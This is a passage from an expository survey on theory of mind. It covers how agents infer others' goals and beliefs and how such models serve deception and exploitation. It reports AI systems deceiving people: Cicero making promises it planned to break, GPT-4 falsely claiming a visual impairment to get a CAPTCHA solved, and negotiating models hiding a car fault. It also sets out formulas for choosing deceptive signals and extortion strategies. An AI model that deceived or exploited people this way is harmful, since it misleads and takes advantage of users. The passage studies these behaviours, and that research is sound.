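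In this example the program could keep watching and perhaps find out. Sometimes even a complete record of behaviour isn't enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 for agents that are not fully rational. The formula for $P(a \mid g)$ makes it easy to see why. It depends only on the product $\beta Q$, and

$$\beta \cdot Q = (2\beta) \cdot \tfrac{Q}{2} = (-\beta) \cdot (-Q)$$

The first version might describe a pedestrian who wants to cross the road and is fairly good at getting what she wants. The second describes one who cares half as much but is twice as reliable, and the third one who wants to stay off the road but consistently chooses the worst way to do so. All three would behave identically wherever the formula applies, so an observer could never tell them apart.

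Programs avoid the third reading by ruling it out in advance. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, infers goals and beliefs together and assumes that $\beta$ is positive. This assumption is sensible because few people systematically defeat their own purposes, but the program does not learn it from people. It is less safe when people do act against their own goals. Someone who keeps breaking a diet might want to lose weight but lack self-control, or might prefer eating cake to losing weight.

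The depth of someone's reasoning can be equally hard to identify. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two agents who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. Suppose there are ten identical items and a level-0 agent claims six. The best response is to claim the other four, so a level-1 agent claims four. The best response to four is six, so a level-2 agent makes the same claim as the level-0 agent, which doesn't think about the other side at all.

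If two explanations of a pedestrian's behavior predict the same actions, someone who only wants to know where she will walk may be able to use either. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help her, because they need to know what she would be glad to get. Not knowing which explanation is right is probably a worse problem for an assistant than for a player who is only predicting an opponent's next move.

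### What language models pick up from text

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Predicting what a character in a story will say is easier if the model keeps track of what the character knows, so training on text somewhat favors learning about minds, even though nobody has programmed in goals or beliefs.

Some evidence suggests that models represent beliefs internally. Nguyen describes research using linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. Researchers gave models stories in which a character had a true or false belief, and the probes could extract what the character believed. That result alone shows only that the information was present. But when the researchers altered the internal numbers along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers to questions about false beliefs changed considerably, so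 the models must have been using at least some of that information. The probes worked better on larger models. They also worked on a model with only 70 million parameters, but there they captured what an all-knowing narrator would report, which is easier than capturing a character's mistaken view.

The usual behavioural test is a question about a story. In the best-known example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. According to Nguyen, models of GPT-4's generation did about as well as children aged seven to ten on some tests and as well as adults on others, and in one study language models beat people on sixth-order questions. But models also failed when researchers made trivial changes to the stories. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

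Replacing them with current scores wouldn't necessarily help. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, finds large gaps in the available tests of social cognition. It also warns that many good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Zhang and Sarkar cite similar evidence from games. Models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with ones that had randomly generated payoffs. When researchers changed the payoffs of a famous game, models kept playing the solution to the original.

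### Answering questions about a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to what they do. Story questions measure only the literal kind, so even a perfect score on them would not show that a machine has the functional kind. We assume that the two go together in people, since a person who can see that her opponent always plays rock will start playing paper.

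To test this, Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They separately asked each model to predict the program's next move. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the reward from the best possible play and the reward the model got. A player who chooses at random against this program averages 0 per round when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1 per round.

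Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, barely lower than that of random play. A simple program that counted past moves and learned from its rewards had a regret of 0.083. Llama 3 70B, a later model, had a regret of 0.238 even when the researchers told it what the opponent was about to do.

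DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), had the opposite problem. The version that Riemer and colleagues tested got its regret down to 0.074, better than the counting program, but predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves correctly. Its regret rose to 0.906 when the other player responded to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat. All of the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The distinction between predicting and adapting has held up better, because the experiment found models that could predict without adapting and one that could adapt without predicting.

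Zhang and Sarkar tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in August 2026. They had to design games in which every level of reasoning leads to a different move, so that a player's move reveals its level. In one game, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20. A player gets a large bonus for picking exactly 3 less than one neighbour's number, and a small bonus for picking exactly 7 more than the other's. If level 0 picks 20, levels 1, 2 and 3 pick 17, 14 and 11, but level 4 picks 18, so a model that has only noticed that the numbers fall by 3 will get level 4 wrong.

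In one condition, the models read a description of the opponent's level of reasoning. They generally found the right response, even when this required ten levels. In the other condition, they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, and their accuracy fell sharply, though by different amounts in different games. Errors in the first condition usually came from miscounting the levels, not from miscalculating a best response. The models did much better when they explicitly reasoned about what the opponent was thinking.

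This fits what Xie, Zhao and Wilson found in their hide-and-seek game, where GPT-5.4 played far better once they told it what its opponent believed. In both experiments, recent models could use a correct description of another player but had trouble working one out from behaviour. Llama 3, by contrast, couldn't reliably use even a correct prediction. The main difficulty may therefore have moved from acting on a model of someone to inferring it, though these studies used different games and only a few models.

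It is also unclear how the models succeed when they do. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested whether language models play strategically but did not isolate the mechanism. A model that guesses 15 after averages of 33 and 22 might be reasoning about the other players or just continuing the series. If the other players suddenly had a reason to guess differently, only a model that was reasoning about them would take that into account.

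One way to get better inferences is to make the model test its ideas. Cross, Xiang and colleagues, in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent in which a language model writes down hypotheses about another player in plain English, such as "the opponent may be countering my last move". The model uses each hypothesis to predict the player's next behaviour, and the program then updates the hypothesis's score $V$:

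$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent trusts a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero gets there after four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76), and a single mistake then drops it to 0.23. This is a rough version of Bayesian inference, except that the language model supplies the hypotheses, so nobody has to list them in advance. The agent outscored other language-model agents in most of the 30 scenarios that Cross and colleagues tried. In three of four environments it also beat agents that had trained for upwards of a billion steps.

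### The objective is separate from the inference

The environments in that experiment included a competitive game, a cooperative cooking task and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same module modeled the other players in every environment, but the reward differed.

Bob's case is even simpler. Whether he wants to help Alice or hinder her, he first has to find out which blocks she is trying to put together, and he does this with the same calculation. Only then does he choose an action:

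$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g P(g \mid \text{Alice's actions}) \; U(a, g)$$

The first factor is what Bob has inferred about Alice's goal $g$. The second, $U(a, g)$, is how much he values the result of action $a$ if her goal is $g$. Suppose he is 88% sure that she wants the yellow block next to the blue one. If $U$ is high when she succeeds, he brings her the yellow block. If we reverse the sign of $U$, he carries it away, even though he is still 88% sure of her goal.

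An agent can also predict what observers will infer from its actions and choose actions that shape those inferences. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses a model of how viewers infer goals to design animated characters whose movements viewers will interpret as helping. The method makes an animated story clearer, but a program could also use it to look helpful when it isn't.

A language model's inferences and actions are not easy to separate, because training may shape both at the same time. Developers therefore have to test what the whole system tends to do, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

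Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped their method would lead to assistants that notice when someone's plan is about to fail and offer to help. They also thought it highly likely that governments, militaries and the security industry would adopt mature versions of similar technology for surveillance or manipulation.

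## How a model of someone's beliefs is used to deceive

In the block world, Bob could hinder Alice by carrying away the block she needed. He could also leave the block where it was and tell her it was in another room. She would then fail because she chose to look there. To deceive her, he has to predict what she will believe after hearing or seeing something, and what she will do about it.

### Choosing what someone will believe

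The calculation resembles the one Bob used to choose a move:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \sum_a P(a \mid b_s) \; U(a)$$

Here $s$ is a signal, meaning anything the deceiver might say or do in front of the target, and $b_s$ is what the target would believe afterwards. $P(a \mid b_s)$ is the probability that someone with that belief takes action $a$, and $U(a)$ is what the deceiver gains from the action. The formula doesn't require the signal to be false. An agent that follows it is honest unless it expects to gain more from a false belief, which it can sometimes create using only true statements.

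Suppose a man is selling a house with a leaking roof. He knows that the buyer hasn't been up to the loft, and he predicts that if he calls the roof sound, she will believe him and offer 20,000 more. This takes only first-order theory of mind, because he is thinking about what she believes about the roof. If he wants to hide that he has to move by September, he has to think about what she thinks he wants, which is second order. If she expects sellers to pretend that they have plenty of time, he also has to allow for her belief that he wants her to think he has plenty of time, which is third order. He might then keep quiet and let a neighbour mention the other people who came to see the house. Once he has predicted her reaction to each signal, choosing the best one doesn't require a higher order.

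*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives an example of second-order reasoning in a game where players hide which team they are on. A red player can see an important piece, the general, and is considering a move that only makes sense for someone who knows where it is. The move gives red away if the blue player knows that red can see the general, but looks innocent if blue thinks red can't. The paper's deceivers stop at the second order because earlier research found that deeper nesting adds little benefit.

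Some deception needs no theory of mind. A seller who never mentions faults will mislead many buyers without thinking about any of them. A program can also learn by trial and error that a certain false signal works. In 2017, researchers at Meta trained a system to negotiate with people, and it learned to feign interest in items that had no value to it.

Whether these cases count as deception depends on the definition. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend someone else to believe it. Forming that intention requires some idea of other people's beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, leave intention out of their definition. They call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on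 that belief, and the sender benefits or could benefit. This definition is easier to apply to machines because researchers can check it without knowing what goes on inside them, but evidence of deception in this sense is not automatically evidence of theory of mind.

People, too, can evidently deceive someone without being able to predict the effect. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, describes a study in which 14 autistic adolescents and adults had to mislead an opponent about where an object was. Of the 43% who succeeded, only a third could correctly say where the opponent would look. That is about two people out of six, so the figures are very rough.

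A developer can't rule out deception by keeping a system's theory of mind weak, since the system can still deceive by repeating habits that worked on earlier targets. Theory of mind matters most when the situation is new or the target has become suspicious, because those habits may then fail.

### A shopper who hides what she likes

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, built a small model in which both deception and a defence against it appear without anyone programming them in. A buyer first walks to one of two stalls, one with apples and one with oranges, and eats the fruit there. The seller sees which stall she chose and knows how far away each one was, but doesn't know which fruit she prefers. He then sets a price for each fruit, and she has to buy one of them. Her total payoff is

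$$r(i_1) - d(i_1) + r(i_3) - m(i_3)$$

where $i_1$ is the fruit she walks to in the first stage and $i_3$ the one she buys in the third, $r$ is how much she values a fruit, $d$ is the distance to it, and $m$ is its price. The two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. The seller's payoff is the price of whatever she buys.

Suppose the apples are 2 steps away and the oranges 8, and the buyer values an apple at 1 and an orange at 9. The table shows what happens if buyers never make mistakes and the seller starts out thinking all preferences are equally likely.

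| Buyer and seller | First trip | Later price of an orange | Buyer's total | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer, trusting seller | orange: 9 − 8 = 1 | just under 8 | about 2 | about 8 |
| Deceptive buyer, trusting seller | apple: 1 − 2 = −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Deceptive buyer, sceptical seller | apple: 1 − 2 = −1 | about 5 | about 3 | about 5 |

The naive buyer has no model of the seller, so she walks to the fruit that is worth the trip. The trusting seller has first-order theory of mind. He infers that nobody would walk 8 steps for an orange worth less than 8 to them, so he charges almost 8.

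The deceptive buyer has second-order theory of mind and works out in advance what the seller will infer. She eats an apple she hardly likes, which at first leaves her 2 worse off than the honest choice would. The seller now believes that an orange is worth less than 8 to her and charges only 4.5, so she ends up 1.5 better off.

The sceptical seller reasons one order higher and knows this trick. Nearly every buyer who models the seller would take the nearby apple, whichever fruit she preferred, so he learns almost nothing from her choice. He ignores it and charges about the same for both fruits. In this example, he recovers only about 0.5 of the 3.5 he lost to the deception, because he no longer has a false belief about her preference but still doesn't know which fruit she prefers.

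Alon and colleagues measure the seller's trust by how far an observation moves his beliefs, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(r \mid a_1) \,\|\, p(r)\big)$$

This compares the seller's beliefs about the buyer's preferences before and after he sees her first choice $a_1$, and is zero if they are the same. When the trusting seller sees the naive buyer walk to the oranges, he narrows his estimate of their value to her from a range of 0 to 10 to a range of 8 to 10, which is a fifth as wide. That is a change of $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. When the sceptical seller sees a buyer take the nearby apple, the change is close to zero.

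Alon and colleagues also gave the buyer fourth-order theory of mind, one order above the sceptical seller, so that she could anticipate his scepticism. This hardly helped her. If she honestly walked to the distant oranges, the seller would take this as a sign of a very strong preference and charge even more. She mostly had to use the same bluff as before, with small improvements when the stalls were about equally far away. They take this as a hint that the benefits of deeper theory of mind level off, at least in games like this one.

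The model supports the first two steps of the warning in the cooperative AI agendas, that theory of mind serves whatever goals an agent has and that its use depends on those goals. Some earlier researchers had rewarded their agents for hiding their intentions. In this model, the buyer's rewards came only from fruit, distance and prices, and she did best by hiding her preferences. Alon and colleagues stress that the deception required conflicting interests as well as theory of mind. If the seller had used what he learned to stock the fruit she liked at the same price, she would have had no reason to hide her preferences.

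But the game is unusually favorable to deception. The buyer meets the seller only once, so she has no reputation to lose, and she knows exactly how he reasons. She also can't prove she is telling the truth. Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people would follow the same pattern.

### What happened when children learned about beliefs

The ideal experiment would improve theory of mind in one of two similar groups and see whether that group becomes less honest. Ding and colleagues did something close to this with three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where the candy was and picked the cup the child pointed to. Children could keep the candy only by lying, and they needed ten candies to win a sticker they had chosen. The study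 used only children who had told the truth all ten times. There were 42 of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

The researchers randomly assigned the children to six sessions about either beliefs or quantities. In one belief exercise, children found that a pencil box held no pencils, and then had to say what someone else would think was inside. Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports that the children taught about beliefs afterwards lied in about 6 of 10 rounds, while the control group, taught about quantities, lied in fewer than 2. The difference lasted for more than a month.

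These children already wanted the candy, so the most natural interpretation is that the training gave them a new way to get it rather than a new wish to deceive. Six sessions about people with mistaken beliefs may instead have made fooling an adult seem like part of the game. Either way, lessons that did not teach lying made lying much more common. The sample was small, though, and the results don't support conclusions about children who already lied.

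Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, ran a similar experiment on lies that spare someone's feelings. They gave children aged nine and ten a disappointing present and continued with the 66 who did not pretend to like it. After four weekly lessons about what characters in stories were thinking, the trained children were more likely than the control group to tell a polite lie about a present. The effect had faded six months later. The stories included persuasion and a double bluff, so the children may have learned about deception directly. The trained children also had all their lessons together with one teacher, so a good or bad class could have affected the result.

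The experiments fit the view that theory of mind makes people better at lying and that their motives determine which lies they tell. Three-year-olds who wanted a sticker used theory of mind to win candies, while older children used it to be polite.

Outside the laboratory, the connection between theory of mind and lying is much weaker. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies covering 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23. This means that differences in theory of mind account for only about 5% of the differences in lying (0.23 squared). The correlation was about as strong for kind lies as for harmful ones. Most of the studies measured both at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

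*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) followed 97 children for about eight months, starting when they were nearly four. Children later lied more if they understood that people want different things, or that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying, although it is the ability that Ding and colleagues had trained and that theory suggests should matter most. Inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response, did predict later lying, perhaps because a child has to suppress the true answer before giving a false one.

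Higher-order theory of mind may help more with keeping up a lie than with telling one. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reviews research in which first-order understanding of false beliefs predicted whether preschoolers lied, and second-order understanding predicted whether they avoided giving themselves away afterwards. For example, a child who says she did not look at a hidden toy must also pretend not to know its name.

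Ringleaders of school bullying have good theory of mind, but this is less relevant to deception. In 1999, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham measured theory of mind by asking 193 children aged seven to ten what characters in stories thought and felt. A ringleader may need this skill to get others to join in or to know what will hurt a victim, but neither has to involve a lie.

### Language models that sell, buy and bid

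Early tests of deception in language models were also based on stories. Hagendorff (2024) described a burglar who wants to know which of two rooms contains something valuable, and asked models which room they would point to. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer 99% of the time. In a harder version, the burglar expected a lie, so the true answer would mislead him. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer 71% of the time in this version when it reasoned step by step. These results showed that a 2023 model could work out which statement would create a false belief. Since many people would approve of lying to a burglar, the results did not show that the model would deceive a customer.

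Newer experiments put models in negotiations. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the seller knew about a transmission fault, and disclosing it risked a lower price. Every model that played the seller concealed the fault. A separate deception-detection program flagged between 83 and 179 cases per 100 negotiations, depending on the pair of models.

Concealing a fault does not require theory of mind, and the sellers do not seem to have adapted their honesty to the buyer. When the buyer was a small Qwen model, a seller more than a hundred times as large lied significantly less often than a small seller did, although a capable model might be expected to lie more to a weak one because the lie is less likely to be caught. This is only one comparison, and the two sellers may differ in many ways besides their understanding of buyers.

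*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that buyers trained with reinforcement learning to get good deals became less honest, even though their reward depended on the deal and not on whether they told the truth. As a check, the researchers also measured the sellers, which they had not trained. The sellers changed significantly in only one of four comparisons with one training method, but became less honest in two of four with another. The second result makes it harder to attribute all of the deception to the training, since the buyers and sellers may also have reacted to each other.

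In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models competed for a client's project, and an auditing program compared their claims with private descriptions of what each could offer. The researchers then asked the models to assess their own statements. Whenever a model correctly classified a statement as deceptive, it defended it, for example as the only way to maximise profit or as what the instructions required. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it did something, but the answers show that these models could recognise at least some of their deception when asked.

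These experiments are better evidence about incentives than about theory of mind, because none of them improved a model's understanding of beliefs while leaving everything else the same, as Ding and colleagues tried to do with children. Street describes an incident that comes closer to showing how a model of someone's beliefs could be used to deceive them. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and told the person that it had a visual impairment. This lie only works on someone who would otherwise suspect a machine. But the model may have repeated a familiar excuse from its training data without working out what the person believed.

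### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy should be a better test, because success depends on judging whom to trust. Seven players, each controlling a European power, make non-binding agreements in private messages and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's program Cicero, released in 2022, predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, planned its own moves, and wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human players' average.

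Meta tried to make Cicero honest by training it on messages that appeared truthful and tying what it said to what it planned to do. This prevented some lies, but Cicero could still plan to help an ally, say so, and then drop the plan when a better move came up.

Park and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2023) that Cicero made promises it already planned to break, rather than just changing its mind later. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then reported to Germany that England was convinced. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and said afterward that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

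Both statements were false, so both are evidence that Meta's safeguards failed, but only the promise to England looks strategic. It fits the formula for deception well, because England had to believe something false for the attack to succeed. The excuse about a girlfriend brought no obvious advantage on the board, and Cicero had probably learned this sort of excuse from the people whose messages it was trained on.

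It is less clear that Cicero won because of deception. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play two dozen games with it. Cicero won most of them, but they concluded that its strength was strategy and that people were still better at persuasion and deception. In particular, its messages did not always match its moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, on the surprising strategies of Meta's Diplomacy programs. One of them, Diplodocus, played a version without messages and raised the standard of play there, partly with an all-or-nothing naval attack on Scandinavia that experienced players would usually avoid. A program can therefore be very strong at Diplomacy without sending messages. *AI Finds A Way* also describes Cicero as having learned to exploit the message phase, so messages may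 have contributed to its success, but we cannot tell how much from its victories alone.

### Whether persuasion needs a model of the individual

A deceiver who knows what a person believes should be able to choose a more convincing message. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by giving language models personal information about the people the models are trying to persuade. Most of the experiments concern political opinions, and persuasion is not always deceptive, but the results are evidence of how much modeling the individual helps a persuader.

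Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to write political messages for 8,587 people, some tailored to the reader's age, politics and other characteristics. The tailored messages changed opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that personalization helps, in debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participant it was debating, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without this information, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

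A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, also from 2025, suggests that personalisation is not the main source of persuasive power. Nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them to use a particular strategy made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a smaller effect. The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

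So a language model can change many people's minds, and mislead them, with arguments that would work on almost anyone. This weakens the case for treating theory of mind as the main danger in mass persuasion. But knowing someone's age and party is a poor substitute for knowing what they believe. A model without personal data can also read a person's objections during the conversation and answer them, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of understanding people. Deception in a negotiation probably depends more on what the individual believes. For example, a lie about the condition of a roof fails if the buyer has read the surveyor's report, even if it would convince other buyers.

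### Using the same model to detect deceit

People are generally poor at detecting lies, and one theory holds that they assume by default that others are telling the truth. A model of the other side can help because it allows a buyer to ask what an honest seller would have done. Suppose that 30% of cars of a certain kind have a bad transmission. Sellers of sound cars mention the transmission 80% of the time, and sellers of faulty ones 20% of the time. If a seller doesn't mention it, the probability of a fault is

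$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

Given the seller's silence, a fault is more than twice as likely as it was before. A buyer who considered only what the seller said would have missed this.

Buyers can also get outside help. When the program in *Thinking Out Loud* warned buyers about deception during negotiations, they made fewer deals, walked away more often and paid lower prices. This is good evidence that warnings can protect buyers from a seller with a real fault to hide, but weaker evidence that they would help in an ordinary market, where false alarms would also drive buyers away from honest sellers.

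Another difficulty is that a buyer who reasons about deception can only recognise the tricks she has thought of. The sceptical seller in the fruit game avoided a false belief because he already had an accurate model of the deceptive buyer. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes adding anomaly detection, which looks for behaviour the agent didn't expect. An agent could then become suspicious without knowing exactly how the other side is deceiving it.

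Suspicion can reduce an agent's rewards when the other side is honest. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents lost rewards because they wrongly concluded that a guileless partner was trying to trick them. The same thing can happen in the fruit game. If the naive buyer walks 8 steps to the oranges, the sceptical seller thinks that a buyer would reveal her preference so openly only if an orange was worth at least 9.75 to her, and charges that much. She values it at only 9, so she buys an apple for 0.25 instead, whereas a trusting seller would have got almost 8.

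## How predicting an opponent is used to exploit it

In the fruit game, the trusting seller charged the naive buyer almost 8 for an orange without telling her anything false. He predicted what she would pay and set his price to match. This is exploitation, in which an agent predicts what another will do and chooses the action that is best for itself if the prediction is right, at the other's expense. Unlike deception, exploitation doesn't require changing what the victim believes. The house buyer who holds out because the seller has to leave by September doesn't need to hide why she is waiting. So a rule against misleading anyone would not stop an AI system from exploiting people.

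### Best responses, and how to play them safely

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper against this player wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. Paper is the best response, and an opponent can find it by counting the player's past moves, without any theory of mind.

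But a player who always chooses paper is also very easy to exploit, because an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round. The opponent may never have had a habit, since someone who chooses at random will play rock in at least four of eight rounds about a quarter of the time. Or the opponent may have played rock on purpose while the stakes were low. Choosing each move with equal probability avoids these dangers because it earns 0 on average against anyone, but for the same reason it never profits from anyone's habits.

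In 2007 Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a compromise for poker programs, which they called a restricted Nash response. The program assumes that the opponent plays as the model predicts with probability $w$, and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the program. It then looks for the strategy that does best under that assumption. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the answer depends on $w$ as follows:

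| Trust in the model ($w$) | Strategy | Average per round if the model is right | Average per round in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| between 2/3 and 8/9 | paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| above 8/9 | always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the middle row gets two thirds of the available profit at a third of the risk. In two-player Texas hold 'em, the researchers found that such strategies still exploited an opponent's tendencies and were much more robust than ordinary best responses. Ganzfried and Sandholm later proposed a stricter method, in which a player risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. This works in poker but not in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who plays safely never gains anything from the other player's mistakes.

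### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In a mixed-motive setting, an exploiter can also make use of the victim's interest in cooperating. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players repeat indefinitely. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does:

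$$s_X - 1 = \chi \, (s_Y - 1)$$

Here $s_X$ is the extorter's average score, $s_Y$ is the victim's, and 1 is what each would get if both always defected. The extortion factor $\chi$ (the Greek letter chi) says how many times larger the extorter's gain over that baseline has to be. An extorter who wants a factor of 3 only needs to remember the last round:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extorter now cooperates |
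|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (about 85%) |
| Only the victim defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extorter defected | 7/26 (about 27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim cooperates every time, the extorter ends up cooperating in seven of every 11 rounds and defecting in the other four. The victim gets 3 in each of the seven rounds and nothing in the other four, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 in each of the seven and 5 in each of the four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The extorter's gain over the baseline of 1 is therefore about 2.73, three times the victim's gain of about 0.91.

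Full cooperation gives the victim the highest score that the extorter's strategy allows, so a victim that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will tend to cooperate more and more. Each gain in the victim's score gives the extorter a gain three times as large. Press and Dyson simulated this with a factor of 5. In all ten of the runs they show, the victim improved its score in small steps until the extorter was getting the maximum of 3.94 and the victim 1.59. They had not proved that this always happens. There is also a limit to how greedy the extorter can be, because as the factor grows, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33 but the victim's approaches 1, which leaves the victim no reason to cooperate.

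The extorter's strategy works against any sequence of moves, so she doesn't have to predict the next one, and the victim gains nothing by remembering more of the game. She only has to predict that the victim will adapt. Press and Dyson note that she can then leave the strategy running without further attention.

### The ultimatum game

Press and Dyson contrast this victim with one who has a theory of mind, by which they mean that he sees the extorter as someone with a strategy of her own, which she might change in response to what he does. They argue that for such a player, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer, but real people often reject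 offers they find unfair.

The victim can likewise refuse by defecting until both players get only 1. This lowers his score by 0.91 per round and the extorter's by 2.73. If she gives in and they start to cooperate fully, he gets 3 instead of 1.91, a gain of 1.09 per round. Ten rounds of full cooperation then make up for twelve rounds of refusal. A player who only makes changes that immediately raise his own score will never try this, because refusing lowers it at first.

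Here theory of mind protects the player who has it, a benefit that the warning in the cooperative AI agendas tends to leave out. But this protection works only if the extorter can respond to his refusal. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, he loses 0.91 a round by refusing and gains nothing. He therefore needs to judge correctly whether she can change her mind, and she has a strong incentive to make him think she can't.

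Experiments with people have given conflicting results. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), an earlier experiment led by Christian Hilbe paired people with extortionate and generous strategies and seemed to refute the theory. The 2015 paper's title states the opposite conclusion, and the paper suggests that the earlier experiment may have given its participants too few chances to learn. Both could be right, since refusing an unfair offer makes sense at first but less sense the longer the other side fails to respond.

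The same mathematics can support an agreement. A related strategy lets a player set the other's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, but not their own. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press proposes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3. Neither could then gain by secretly defecting, and if one defected, the other could lower that player's score by the same amount for the same length of time.

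### Why extortion does badly in large populations

In the same discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" in the paper's title. They pointed out that a single opponent who changes strategy is adapting, and that only a population evolves. The distinction matters because a successful strategy spreads through a population, so extorters increasingly meet each other. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything and both get 1.

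In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated populations in which players copy others who are doing well. Extortion survived only in very small populations, where beating one's neighbour matters more than scoring well. With the values they used, a population of more than ten was too large. In larger populations, extorters could still help cooperation by breaking up a population of constant defectors, after which cooperative strategies took over.

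The strategies that do well in large populations are almost the reverse of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous players, who always return cooperation and punish defection only mildly. A generous player never scores higher than its opponent, because either both get the full reward of mutual cooperation or the generous player gets less than the other. Yet in all but the smallest populations, generous players could replace extorters but could not be replaced by them. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, the population spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. On Edge, Dyson pointed to a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin with the same pattern, in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but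 had a low total score.

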